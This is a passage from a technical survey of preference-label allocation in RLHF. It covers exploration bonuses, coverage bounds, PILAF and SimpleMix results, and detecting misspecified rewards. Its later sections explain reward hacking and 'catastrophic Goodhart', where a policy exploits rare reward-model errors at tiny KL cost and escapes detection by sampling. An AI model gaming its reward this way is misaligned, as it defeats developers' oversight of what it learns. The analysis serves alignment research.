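to each method's win rate w after n labels, where a and b are constants, and extended both curves. The offline curve would have to remain accurate for 5,000 times as many labels as the experiment used. The formula also assumes that every method's win rate eventually approaches 100%.

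Exploration accounts for only part of even the tenfold saving. The team also tested an online method that updated the policy after every 64 labels but chose two of the 16 outputs at random. It did much better than offline training, partly because its labels covered the current policy's outputs. The separate reward model was also important, since the best version the team found without one was only somewhat better than offline training. The online method also needed an "affirmative nudge", a small positive number added to each reinforcement signal. Without it, performance collapsed after a certain number of batches, and the usual remedies of a lower learning rate or an earlier checkpoint gave worse results.

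The fairest way to measure the effect of exploration is to compare this online method with the full method. The full method did better, probably mainly because of how it selected pairs. It also used a larger network to turn the language model's features into a reward, but the team found that a larger network didn't help the other methods. The paper shows the difference only as curves and gives no separate figure for the labels saved by exploration, though that saving must be a smaller factor than the total saving.

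The selection rule is close to the infomax rule that performed worse in 2024. It may have worked better here because the policy kept improving, so the uncertain pairs contained more and more good outputs. But all the candidates came from the current policy. An exploit with probability 0.0001 would be among the 16 candidates for only 1.6 of every 1,000 prompts, so even perfect selection would show it to raters once or twice in 1,000 labels.

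### Why passive sampling can need exponentially many labels

Selecting among π's outputs doesn't help if π almost never produces the best one. An output with probability 0.001 under π and a true advantage of 7β should receive about half of the next policy's probability, according to the formula for that policy. As β shrinks, exponentially rarer outputs with the same reward advantage should receive a large share, and passive sampling takes exponentially longer to find them.

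*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) analyzes training that always draws both outputs of a pair from the current policy, in a problem with just two possible outputs. It proves that, for some starting policies, there is a fixed chance that every policy so far is still clearly worse than the best one after ½ · e^(1/(8β)) labels. That is 6 labels at β = 0.05, about 260 at β = 0.02 and 134,000 at β = 0.01. These values of β are realistic. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) cites an optimum of around 0.01 to 0.02 for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

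Xie and colleagues' remedy, XPO, changes one line of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. The change adds a term that lowers the probability of outputs the reference model has already generated, which leaves more probability for others. With this term, the number of labels needed depends on how well the best possible sampler could cover all the candidate policies, rather than how well the reference model does. But the error bound contains the factor e^(2R), where R is the range of the true rewards. Since the error falls with the square root of the number of labels, the number needed grows as e^(4R), which is about 160,000 for R = 3.

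In 2025, Chen and colleagues traced this exponential dependence to lopsided comparisons, like those with the old model above, and removed it. Their method, SE-POPO, gives a bonus for a high predicted chance of beating a comparison policy, and periodically replaces that comparison policy with a newer one. The comparison policy therefore improves along with the policy being trained, and the number of labels needed grows only polynomially with R.

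The choice of opponent also causes problems in other methods. Li and Yan constructed problems with three outputs in which exploration can fail for exponentially many labels. In one, both outputs in each pair come from the current policy, and they may never be compared with the output that the policy's bonus uses as a baseline. In another, one output always comes from a poor reference model. Li and Yan propose comparing the outputs of successive policies. They prove that this avoids the exponential growth, but their bound increases with the square of the number of possible outputs, which is extremely large for a language model. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) uses the same pairing with penalties other than KL divergence.

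Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that training without bonuses can still have a total shortfall that grows only with the logarithm of the number of labels. Each pair in their method has one output from the latest policy and one from the reference model. The result is consistent with the earlier lower bound because their guarantee contains the factor e^(1/β), for rewards between 0 and 1. This factor is about 7 at β = 0.5 and 5 × 10²¹ at β = 0.02. With a strong KL penalty (large β), the best policy stays close enough to the reference for ordinary samples to include everything important. With a weak penalty (small β), the guarantee is too loose to be useful, and deliberate exploration may be necessary.

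### Optimism bonuses in practice

Adding an exploration bonus doesn't ensure exploration. Li and colleagues proved that the usual theoretical formula for the bonus has no effect on the policy under a KL penalty. The formula favors reward models under which the best policy would get a high score. Labels determine only differences in reward, so training can raise that score by adding the same number to every reward, which leaves the policy unchanged. XPO and similar methods work because their practical versions use approximations that avoid this problem.

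The measured gains on ordinary prompts are modest. With a reward model as judge, a Mistral model's win rate was 78.4% with plain DPO, 79.7% to 81.0% with Li and colleagues' three bonuses, and 77.6% to 79.7% with three earlier bonuses, including XPO. The new bonuses helped more on difficult mathematics. For that experiment, Li and colleagues removed about 5,000 training problems that the starting model could solve within two attempts and used an automatic checker to label answers. The average share of test problems that the trained model solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 56.9% with DPO to about 62% with the bonuses. Exploration should help most on such difficult problems, because correct answers are rare under the starting policy.

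Zhang and colleagues base their exploration bonus on past comparisons, making it larger for pairs whose features differ in ways that earlier labels rarely covered. On prompts like those used in training, the win rate rose from 72.5% with DPO to 74.1%. Doubling the bonus's weight canceled the gain, reducing the win rate to 72.4%.

A policy trained with a bonus can serve as e. It is a complete language model, so developers can calculate its probabilities and sample from it with little compute. On current evidence, the extra training run is easier to justify for hard problems with rare good answers than for routine chatbot prompts.

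### Exploring prompts as well as responses

The best-of-256 example assumed that the exploit was equally likely on every prompt. Suppose instead that it occurs on only one prompt in 1,000, where 10% of π's outputs contain it. Its overall rate is still 0.0001, but 1,000 best-of-256 picks on prompts from the usual distribution would contain it about once instead of 25 times. Generating more responses per prompt can't reveal the exploit if no prompt in the sample triggers it. If developers choose prompts so that a tenth of the sample can trigger the exploit, raters will see it about 10 times with ordinary sampling and 100 times with best-of-256.

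Some existing methods select prompts. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes Active Preference Optimization, which chooses prompts with uncertain preferences, and BAL-PM, which considers the reward model's uncertainty while favoring varied prompts. Asghari and colleagues left prompt selection to future work.

Changing the prompts also changes the importance weights. If ρ(x) is the probability of prompt x in normal use, the target is ρ(x)π(y | x), and the weight is the target divided by the probability with which the developers drew the prompt and output together. As with pairs of outputs, they can keep every weight at or below 1/α by tossing one coin to choose the source of both the prompt and the output, instead of a separate coin for each. If all the prompts came from an exploratory source, the weights might have no useful upper limit.

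## Splitting labels to train a reward model

A reward model used for training has to be accurate on the next policy's outputs. Theorists therefore start from coverage, which measures how well the labeled outputs represent another policy's outputs, when deciding how many labels each sampler should get.

### Global and local coverage

If the labeled outputs come from q, the coverage coefficient of a policy p is

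C(p) = the largest value of p(y | x) / q(y | x), over all prompts x and outputs y

A coefficient of 1 means p and q are identical. In the earlier exploit example, training raised the exploit's probability from 0.001 to 0.523, so the next policy has a coefficient of 523 if all the labels are on-policy.

Song and colleagues use two versions of the coefficient. The global coefficient is the largest C(p) over all policies. A policy could put all its probability on one output, so the global coefficient is finite only if q can produce every output, and it is at least the number of possible outputs. For replies of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, that number is about 10⁴⁷⁰. The local coefficient is the largest C(p) over policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy π₀.

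If all the labels come from π₀ and the learned reward has a mean squared error of δ on these outputs, the policy's shortfall from the best achievable value is at most proportional to C√δ. For reinforcement learning with a separate reward model whose scores lie between −R and R, C can be the local coefficient, taken over policies within 2R/β nats. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which has no separate reward model, needs the global coefficient.

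Song and colleagues show why with an example in which there are three possible outputs and π₀ never produces the third. DPO can make the first two slightly less likely than they should be, which leaves some probability for the third. The error on the labeled outputs is tiny, but the KL divergence from π₀ is infinite. Reinforcement learning avoids this because it computes the KL penalty on the policy's own samples.

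The local coefficient is finite but can be enormous. With scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.05, the limit is 40 nats, so training could make an output up to e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷, times as likely. Although the theorem explains why the two methods behave differently, it therefore doesn't guarantee that a realistic number of labels will be enough.

Song and colleagues also developed Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which applies DPO to an existing set of labels and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh outputs from the current policy. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%, as judged by GPT-4, and reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49 nats. The fresh outputs need no labels, so developers can get some of the benefit of on-policy sampling without spending any of the labeling budget on it.

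### What a mixture guarantees

The limits that a mixture puts on importance weights carry over to coverage. Since q is never less than απ or (1 − α)e,

C(π) ≤ 1/α and C(e) ≤ 1/(1 − α)

If e matches the next policy in the exploit example, an even split reduces that policy's coefficient from 523 to at most 2.

An even split makes the larger of the two limits as small as possible, as it did for estimation. Moving from α = 0.5 to α = 0.8 lowers the limit for π from 2 to 1.25 and raises the limit for e from 2 to 5. Since √δ shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, keeping the same guarantee for e would take 6.25 times as many labels. This is a worst case because the bound assumes that the reward model's errors are concentrated where labels are scarcest.

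### On-policy rounds can improve their own coverage

These limits apply to a single batch. With several rounds, each update changes the policy that generates the next batch. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) show in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that this can make deliberate exploration unnecessary. They study DPO with rewards that are weighted sums of known features and measure coverage by how much those features vary under each policy. If a batch is large enough, the updated policy is closer to the best one and covers it better. The next batch is then more informative, and the error shrinks by a constant factor per round.

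If C is the initial coverage coefficient and ε is the target error, a learner that labels only the starting policy's outputs needs on the order of C/ε² labels. With on-policy rounds, the part of the label count that depends on coverage is on the order of C log(1/ε). For C = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, that is about 2,300 labels instead of 100,000, ignoring constants.

The theorem guarantees improvement only if each batch is larger than a threshold of roughly C. If a policy almost never produces the best output, C can be far larger than any labeling budget. Xie and colleagues found the same obstacle for passive sampling.

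For that situation, Kim and colleagues propose drawing half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed exploratory distribution. They choose the exploratory distribution by G-optimal design, a statistical method that minimizes the largest uncertainty about any output. Two rounds are then enough, and the number of labels needed depends on the number of features but not on C. In the first round, the exploratory half makes the reward estimate tolerably accurate for all outputs, so the updated policy covers the best policy. In the second round, the on-policy half makes the estimate accurate for the outputs the updated policy is likely to produce.

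The proof needs both halves, but it doesn't show that 50% is the best share. Any fixed share would probably work, though it would take more labels as the share approached 0% or 100%. The design is also defined over all possible outputs to every prompt, so developers could only approximate it for a language model, for example by selecting from a pool of samples.

### PILAF's tilted pairs

In *PILAF*, Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) also arrive at a split of about half, but they start by asking which pairs people should label so that fitting the labels moves the policy in the direction that most improves its true value. This value is the average true reward minus β times the KL divergence from π₀.

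They start from DPO, in which the policy doubles as a reward model. Its implicit reward for an output is

r(y) = β log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

leaving out the prompt. Outputs that training has made more likely have a high implicit reward. PILAF (short for Policy-Interpolated Learning for Aligned Feedback) uses this reward to tilt the current policy in two directions:

π⁺(y) = π(y) e^(r(y)) / Z⁺ and π⁻(y) = π(y) e^(−r(y)) / Z⁻

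Dividing by Z⁺ = Σ π(y) e^(r(y)) and Z⁻ = Σ π(y) e^(−r(y)) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The policy π⁺ moves further in the direction training has taken so far, and π⁻ moves partway back toward π₀.

For each prompt, developers toss a coin that comes up heads with probability

Z⁺Z⁻ / (1 + Z⁺Z⁻)

On heads, they draw one output from π⁺ and the other from π⁻. On tails, they draw both from π.

For example, suppose a prompt has two possible replies, A and B, each with probability 0.5, and implicit rewards of 1 and −1. Then Z⁺ and Z⁻ are both 1.54, and the coin comes up heads 70% of the time. A tilted pair takes A from π⁺ with probability 88% and B from π⁻ with probability 88%. With PILAF, 70% of the labels compare A with B, up from 50% with on-policy sampling, which would waste the other half on comparing a reply with an identical copy.

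### Why the gradients match

Take one pair of outputs. Let Δ be the difference between their implicit rewards and Δ* the difference between their true rewards. When DPO fits the labels, the pair changes the policy in proportion to

σ(Δ*) − σ(Δ)

that is, the gap between the true and predicted chances that a rater prefers the first output. To increase the policy's true value as fast as possible, the change should instead be proportional to Δ* − Δ, averaged over on-policy pairs. The direction in which each pair pushes the policy's parameters is the same in both cases, so only these factors differ.

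For small errors, a first-order approximation gives

σ(Δ*) − σ(Δ) ≈ σ′(Δ) · (Δ* − Δ), where σ′(Δ) = 1 / (2 + e^Δ + e^(−Δ))

Here σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid, which is 0.25 for evenly matched outputs and 0.045 for outputs whose implicit rewards differ by 3. With on-policy sampling, an error on a pair of the second kind therefore has about 5.5 times less influence than it should.

PILAF makes up for this by showing raters lopsided pairs more often. Compared with on-policy sampling, and averaged over the order of the two outputs, a pair appears with relative frequency

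(2 + e^Δ + e^(−Δ)) / (2 (1 + Z⁺Z⁻))

The 2 in the numerator comes from the on-policy pairs, and the two exponentials come from the tilted pairs. Their sum is 1/σ′(Δ), which cancels the unwanted slope. They combine this way only if the coin has exactly the stated probability. This leaves a constant for each prompt, 1 + Z⁺Z⁻, which the theoretical version removes by weighting that prompt's loss by the same constant.

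The match is only first-order, so the correction can be too small or much too large. If DPO treats two outputs as equal when the true difference is 3, the correction is 1.8 instead of 3. If it rates one output 3 higher when they are equal, as with an exploit, the correction is 10 instead of 3. Both corrections go in the right direction, but the second is more than three times the correct size. Feng and colleagues' bound on this error grows as e^(2R), where R is the largest absolute reward.

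Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) reach the same first-order match by a different proof in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. They warn that the match can fail badly when the rewards have a wide range or the current fit is poor, and that training can then slow down or diverge. They also construct a case in which no policy of the available form is optimal. In that case, reinforcement learning with an accurate reward model finds the best available policy, while DPO with PILAF's sampler does no better than ordinary DPO.

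PILAF also has a statistical justification. Lopsided pairs are each less informative, which is why the selection rule of Shen and colleagues favors evenly matched ones. PILAF instead samples lopsided pairs more often, which makes the total information in each direction proportional to how much that direction matters for the policy's value. With n labels and d parameters, the shortfall in value is at most a constant times d/n for large n, for any true reward the model can represent.

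### Why tilted pairs get at least half the labels

The coin favors tilted pairs whenever Z⁺Z⁻ exceeds 1, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality shows that it can never be less than 1:

1 = ( Σ π )² = ( Σ √(π e^r) · √(π e^(−r)) )² ≤ ( Σ π e^r ) · ( Σ π e^(−r) ) = Z⁺Z⁻

Tilted pairs therefore get at least half the labels for every prompt, and purely on-policy pairs get the rest. The split is even only if every output π can produce has the same implicit reward. This is true before training, when π equals π₀ and the tilted pairs are also on-policy.

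The share of labels given to tilted pairs rises as the implicit rewards spread out. If the rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation s, Z⁺Z⁻ is e^(s²), so the share is 56% at s = 0.5, 73% at s = 1 and 98% at s = 2.

This derivation favors mild exploration. At β = 0.1, the current policy is proportional to π₀e^(10r) and π⁺ to π₀e^(11r), so π⁺ extends the shift made by training by only a tenth. An output with probability 0.0001 under the current policy and an implicit reward 3 above the rest is about 20 times as likely under π⁺. Raters would see it in about 1 of 1,000 PILAF pairs, compared with 25 of 1,000 best-of-256 picks if it also had the highest score. If training has not yet made a particular exploit more likely, π⁺ won't either.

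### PILAF in practice

Computing Z⁺ and Z⁻ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so the practical version replaces both with 1, which makes the coin fair and removes the prompt weights. Feng and colleagues also tilt each token instead of each whole output. To sample from π⁺, they multiply the current model's logits (the raw scores from which a model computes token probabilities) by 1 + β and subtract β times the reference model's logits. To sample from π⁻, they multiply the current model's logits by 1 − β and add β times the reference model's logits.

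They justify the fair coin by arguing that e^r stays close to 1 when β is small, but this isn't true late in training. In their own experiment, β was 0.1 and PILAF's final policy was 25 nats from π₀, so the average implicit reward was 2.5 and Z⁺ was at least 12 at a typical prompt. The coin depends only on the product Z⁺Z⁻, though, which can still be close to 1 if outputs to the same prompt have similar implicit rewards. The paper doesn't report this product. If it was much larger than 1, the experiment used fewer tilted pairs than it should have under the theory.

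The experiment started from Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on the preferred replies in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. A reward model, Skywork-Reward-8B, supplied the preference labels and scored the final policies. In the iterative setting, the team collected labels for all prompts, trained on them, and repeated the process. They compared methods only in the second round, since PILAF is identical to on-policy sampling in the first. In the online setting, they collected new labels at every training step.

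| Source of each pair | Iterative: reward | Iterative: KL (nats) | Online: reward | Online: KL (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both from the current policy | −10.16 | 35.2 | −4.96 | 21.5 |
| Best and worst of 8, by implicit reward | −10.13 | 32.4 | −5.54 | 12.4 |
| Current policy and reference model | −10.51 | 22.9 | −6.42 | 16.5 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −4.88 | 15.4 |

PILAF got the highest reward in both settings, with far less KL divergence than on-policy sampling. In the iterative setting, it reached the other methods' final rewards after about 40% less training. Feng and colleagues describe this as saving over 40% of the annotation and computation costs.

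The saving in labels is plausible, since a run that stops early uses fewer of them. The saving in computation is smaller if most of the computation goes to generating outputs. A tilted output requires running both the current and the reference model, so a PILAF pair takes 1.5 times as much computation to generate on average, and generating 60% as many pairs would take 90% as much computation as before. In the online setting, on-policy sampling ended with almost the same reward as PILAF, whose advantage was mainly in KL divergence. The results come from one model size and the tables have no error bars, so the 40% saving is promising but too uncertain to plan a budget around.

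### Mixing two sources in equal parts

PILAF's exploratory outputs come from a modified copy of the current policy. In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) tested a simpler mixture, with outputs from other models as the exploratory half. They used 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset whose replies come from models ranging from small open ones to GPT-4. For the on-policy half, they sampled new replies from the model they were about to train. A 27-billion-parameter reward model labeled all the pairs, and each DPO run used the same number of pairs, so only the source differed.

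Li and Khashabi first compared the two sources by type of task, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On-policy data gave a win rate 5.7 percentage points higher on mathematics and 7.0 points higher on coding. Data from other models did better on creative writing, by 2.9 points, and on personal recommendations, by 3.3 points. The length of the replies didn't explain the difference. They conclude that on-policy data help most where an answer is objectively right or wrong, while open-ended tasks benefit from a range of other models' replies. The evidence for such a general rule is thin, because it comes from four categories of a single benchmark.

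SimpleMix combines the sources in equal parts. The table gives its length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model judges the replies. HelpSteer2 is a second preference dataset, and DPO-Mix-P is an earlier relative of PILAF that tilts the policy more strongly.

| Method | Tulu-3-8B, UltraFeedback | Tulu-3-8B, HelpSteer2 | Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | Llama-3.1-8B, HelpSteer2 |
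| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No preference training | 8.5% | 8.5% | 24.4% | 24.4% |
| Other models' outputs only | 14.2% | 14.7% | 27.9% | 24.8% |
| On-policy outputs only | 15.2% | 15.3% | 27.3% | 25.1% |
| HyPO | 18.1% | 18.2% | 27.9% | 27.2% |
| DPO-Mix-P | 17.3% | 17.8% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| SimpleMix | 20.6% | 21.1% | 29.4% | 29.1% |

SimpleMix came first in all four columns. The paper's headline gain of 6.03 points over single-source training matches the average for Tulu, while the average for Llama is about 3.0 points. HyPO, which uses no labels on on-policy outputs, achieved more than half of SimpleMix's gain over training on other models' outputs in three of the four columns. DPO-Mix-P beat plain on-policy training by 2 to 2.5 points in those three columns and by half a point in the fourth. These modest gains are some independent support for tilted sampling.

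Li and Khashabi then varied the mixing ratio while keeping the total amount of data fixed. The even split did best for both models, but the error bars are wide, so the experiment is stronger evidence for mixing than for choosing 50% over nearby shares.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, got most of the benefit from a much smaller on-policy share. They replaced some of the rejected replies in UltraFeedback with on-policy ones. When the preferred replies were high-quality, the AlpacaEval win rate was 34.5% without on-policy data, 39.4% with 10% and 39.2% with 20%. Accuracy on a truthfulness benchmark fell by about two points with either 10% or 20%. They didn't test larger shares because earlier work had found that too much on-policy data can make training unstable.

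### When on-policy data help and when they don't

The best source can depend on how good the current policy is. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained three models for two rounds of DPO, using either UltraFeedback's replies or on-policy replies in each round. PairRM, a small preference model, relabeled all the pairs, so both sources had the same rater. The table shows the win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

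| First round, second round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No preference training | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Other models, none | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| On-policy, none | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Other models, other models | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Other models, on-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| On-policy, other models | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| On-policy, on-policy | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

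In the first round, on-policy data improved Llama-3 by 9.5 points, while other models' outputs improved it by 3.1. Zephyr gained 5.6 points from on-policy data and 12.7 from other models' outputs. On-policy data made Phi-2 worse. But after Zephyr had trained for a round on other models' outputs, a round of on-policy data improved it four times as much as another round on other models' outputs.

Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. In the first, which they call preference injection, the policy rarely produces good replies, so it learns more from a diverse set of replies. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it can already produce good replies and learns more from comparing high-quality ones.

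In one experiment, Zephyr was trained on Llama-3 outputs to separate the effects of diversity and quality from the effect of which model wrote the replies. These outputs are off-policy for Zephyr, but they are better and less diverse than UltraFeedback's replies. In the first round, they gave a gain of only 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. After a first round on UltraFeedback, they gave 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for a second round on UltraFeedback. The Llama-3 outputs were off-policy in both rounds, so that can't explain the reversal. The two-stage account fits the result well, though the experiment covers only one model and one pair of datasets.

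The paper also proposes a test for the boundary between the stages. For each prompt, a rater compares each of two replies from the current policy with each of two replies from the other source. If the current policy wins more than half of the comparisons, training uses its outputs; otherwise, training uses the other source. The current policy won 62% of the comparisons for Llama-3 at the start, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2, and the test picked the better source in each case.

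The test was clearly wrong once in the DPO experiments. After a round of on-policy training, Zephyr won 58% of the comparisons, so the test favored more on-policy data, but other models' outputs improved Zephyr by 8.5 points and its own by only 5.5. The test failed more badly with SLiC-HF, a different training method. After a round on other models' outputs, Llama-3 won 66% of the comparisons, so the test again favored on-policy data, but the on-policy round cut Llama-3's win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%.

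Even so, the test is cheap enough to run with human labelers. With 200 comparisons on separate prompts, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, enough to tell 62% from 40%. These comparisons are also useful training labels because each directly compares the two sources.

### Whether an even split fits these results

Each round of the two-round runs used only one source, but two of the four sequences used each source once, which amounts to an even split of the whole budget. For Llama-3, these two sequences scored 4 and 8 points lower than on-policy data alone. For Zephyr, one scored 9.5 points higher than the better single source and the other scored 1.6 points lower. For Phi-2, both were slightly worse than using only other models' outputs.

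An even split was rarely the best choice, but it could reduce the risk of a poor result. Training on other models' outputs first and on-policy data second was never more than 4 points behind the best sequence for any of the three models. Zephyr lost 14 points when trained only on on-policy data, and Llama-3 lost almost 17 when trained only on other models' outputs. Zephyr also lost 11 points when the order was reversed, so the same overall split gave very different results depending on the order, which matters for any plan that changes the shares between rounds.

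The two main experiments found different benefits from on-policy data. Li and Khashabi's Llama-3.1 gained 2.9 points from on-policy data and 3.5 from UltraFeedback's replies, while Sun and colleagues' Llama-3 gained 9.5 and 3.1, respectively. The models are closely related and the prompts came from the same dataset, but the rater, sampling procedure and training settings differed, and any of these could have caused the gap. A share of on-policy data tuned in one setup may therefore not suit another.

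Together, the results support starting near an even split if little is known about the two sources, and shifting labels toward on-policy outputs if raters prefer them in a pilot. They don't support keeping the split at exactly 50% throughout.

### Reward models as raters

The training experiments by Feng, Li and Khashabi, Sun and Pan used labels from reward models or similar preference models. This made it affordable to label tens of thousands of pairs several times over, but it leaves out three features of human labeling that could change the best split.

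People make more mistakes on some outputs than on others. If random answers reverse a fraction f of a rater's labels, a comparison between nearly equal outputs carries (1 − 2f)² as much information as it would without errors. With f = 0.05 for on-policy pairs and f = 0.15 for exploratory ones, an exploratory label carries about 60% as much information as an on-policy one. A reward model answers equally consistently on familiar and strange outputs, so these experiments may overstate the value of exploration where strange outputs are hard for people to judge.

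Raters also take longer to label difficult outputs, and all these experiments measure the budget in labels rather than hours. If an exploratory comparison takes twice as long to read as a current-policy one, raters who split their labels evenly spend two thirds of their time on exploration.

The third problem is how the experimenters measured success. Feng and colleagues used the same reward model to label the pairs and to score the results, so a policy that learned to exploit that model's mistakes would have appeared to improve. The other experiments used separate benchmarks, but AlpacaEval's judge is also a language model and can share biases with the rater.

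### Stronger models as explorers

In the UltraFeedback experiments, the off-policy replies often came from a better model than the one being trained. GPT-4 wrote some of the replies, and the models in training had at most 8 billion parameters. The gains could come from exposure to unfamiliar outputs or to better ones.

Several results suggest that the quality of the replies matters. Li and Khashabi tried to make the policy's own replies more diverse by raising the temperature to 2 and 3 or by prompting for variety. The win rate fell each time, from 26.9% at temperature 1 to as low as 21.4%, and the average reward of the replies fell too. SimpleMix's data had a much higher average reward than any of these. When Li and Khashabi kept only the best 40% of UltraFeedback and mixed it with an equal amount of on-policy data, SimpleMix improved further. The boundary test also compares quality, since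 it depends on whose replies the rater prefers.

Pan and colleagues found that better preferred replies raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 7 to 9 points when the gap in quality between preferred and rejected replies stayed about the same. Widening the gap while keeping the same preferred replies added only about 1 point. They proved that DPO with fixed preferred replies and on-policy rejected ones is approximately the same as training the model to imitate the preferred replies. In their tests, plain imitation did nearly as well as DPO, with win rates of 18.7% compared with 19.0% on one dataset and 35.8% compared with 37.6% on the other.

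This limits what the experiments can show about reward models. DPO trains the policy directly, so a good reply from a stronger model can help by giving the policy an example to copy. A separate reward model only learns to score that reply, and the policy still has to find similar ones through reinforcement learning. Developers of the strongest models have no better model to sample from, so their exploratory outputs will often be worse than their on-policy ones. If they followed the boundary test, they would nearly always choose on-policy data, even if the exploratory outputs revealed serious errors in the reward model.

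Mixed data also performed best in the experiment by Bai and colleagues, which avoids several of these problems because people labeled the pairs and all the outputs came from the developers' own models. However, the team tested only one mixture.

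## Splitting labels to detect a misspecified reward

A reward is misspecified if the outputs that score highest are not the ones people want. Developers buy detection labels to learn whether the reward model still has an error of this kind, what it looks like and how often it occurs. They can't learn this from the reward model's accuracy on the current policy's outputs, because optimization can turn a very small average error into a large loss.

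### How a small average error becomes a large loss

Suppose half of the current policy's ordinary outputs are good, with a true reward of 1, and half are bad, with a true reward of 0. The reward model scores them all correctly. But one output in 1,000 is an exploit with a true reward of 0 and a score of 2. On the current policy's outputs, the average error is only 0.002, and the correlation between scores and true rewards is 0.99. When two outputs have different true rewards, the reward model gives the better one a higher score 99.8% of the time.

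With β = 0.1, the formula for the next policy gives the exploit a probability of 98%. The average true reward falls from 0.50 to 0.02, whereas training on correct scores would have raised it to almost 1. The regret, or shortfall from the best achievable result, is almost 500 times the average error.

A low enough average error would guarantee low regret. If every output has a probability of at least p under the labeled distribution, an average error of ε means no single score is wrong by more than ε/p, so the regret is at most 2ε/p. But a language model has so many possible outputs that p is practically 0, and no error that developers could measure is small enough for this guarantee to help.

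*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in terms of this gap. A proxy reward must correlate with the true reward on the behavior of some base policy, and hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under that base policy. In one of the paper's simulations, a few automated cars regulate traffic among human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes because the two correlate when people drive normally. Optimizing for speed broke the correlation and made commutes worse than before. The same pattern appeared in simulations of pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in RLHF.

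Benchmark accuracy has a similar weakness. In *RewardBench 2*, reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all trained policies of about the same quality. Policy quality dropped significantly when the reward model had a different base model from the policy or was trained on different prompts.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

Developers usually rely on the KL penalty to limit the damage from reward errors. Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can fail completely if the errors are heavy-tailed. They call this failure catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

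An output's score U is V + X, where V is its true value and X is the reward model's error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. Power laws have heavy tails, while normal and exponential distributions have light ones.

Suppose the base policy's scores have a heavy tail and a finite mean. Then for any target M and any limit ε, however small, there is a policy whose average score exceeds M and whose KL divergence from the base policy is below ε. The proof constructs one. Choose a high threshold t, and let s be the base policy's probability of scoring above it. Raise that probability to c/t, and keep the relative probabilities the same on each side of the threshold. The high-scoring outputs then add at least about c to the average score, at a cost of roughly

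(c/t) · log( (c/t) / s )

nats. With a heavy tail, this cost falls toward 0 as t grows.

For example, let s = t⁻³ and c = 10. At t = 10,000, the policy scores above the threshold once in 1,000 outputs, and the KL divergence is 0.02 nats. At t = 1,000,000, it does so once in 100,000 outputs, and the divergence is 0.0003 nats. The average score rises by more than 10 in both cases. If the tail is exponential, with s = e⁻ᵗ, the same construction gives a divergence of about 10 nats at either threshold. Any policy that raises the average score by 10 then has a divergence of at least 7.6 nats.

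If the true value V has a light tail, a policy very close to the base policy must have almost the same average V, so the score can grow without limit while the true value barely changes. This part of the theory doesn't require the errors to be independent of V. It applies to language models because the score depends only on the finished text.

The theorem shows that such policies exist and that a KL penalty doesn't exclude them, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence will both grow under the usual objective, and that the true value may grow too. They are more worried about training that caps the divergence or holds it near a fixed target. Such a policy would also be hard to detect. At t = 1,000,000, a sample of 3,000 on-policy outputs has only a 3% chance of containing any of the outputs responsible for the high average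 score.

Suppose the errors are independent of the true value V, and both have light tails. If V also has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the average true value grow without bound.

This result requires the reward model's errors to be independent of the true value V. Suppose V follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes errors only on mediocre outputs, those with V between −1 and 1. These errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Nearly all extremely high scores then come from mediocre outputs with large errors, so selecting for ever higher scores stops improving the true value. The average true value of the selected outputs approaches 1, because outputs near the top of the mediocre range need the smallest errors to get a high score. Kwa and colleagues, who gave this example, incorrectly state the limit as 0. They suspect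 that this sort of dependence explains the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured, since the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seem to have light tails.

### The tails of real reward models

Their evidence comes from two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 replies from a Llama chat model were approximately normally distributed. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked light-tailed, but it was unclear whether Starling's were. The automated search described earlier found no sequence with both a very high score and a realistic probability.

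This is reasonable evidence about ordinary outputs, but the theorem concerns much rarer ones. A sample of 16,000 replies tells us little about outputs less common than 1 in 5,000, but the power-law example depends on outputs with probability 10⁻¹² or less. Light tails also don't rule out the exploit with a score of 2, because it needs no extreme scores.

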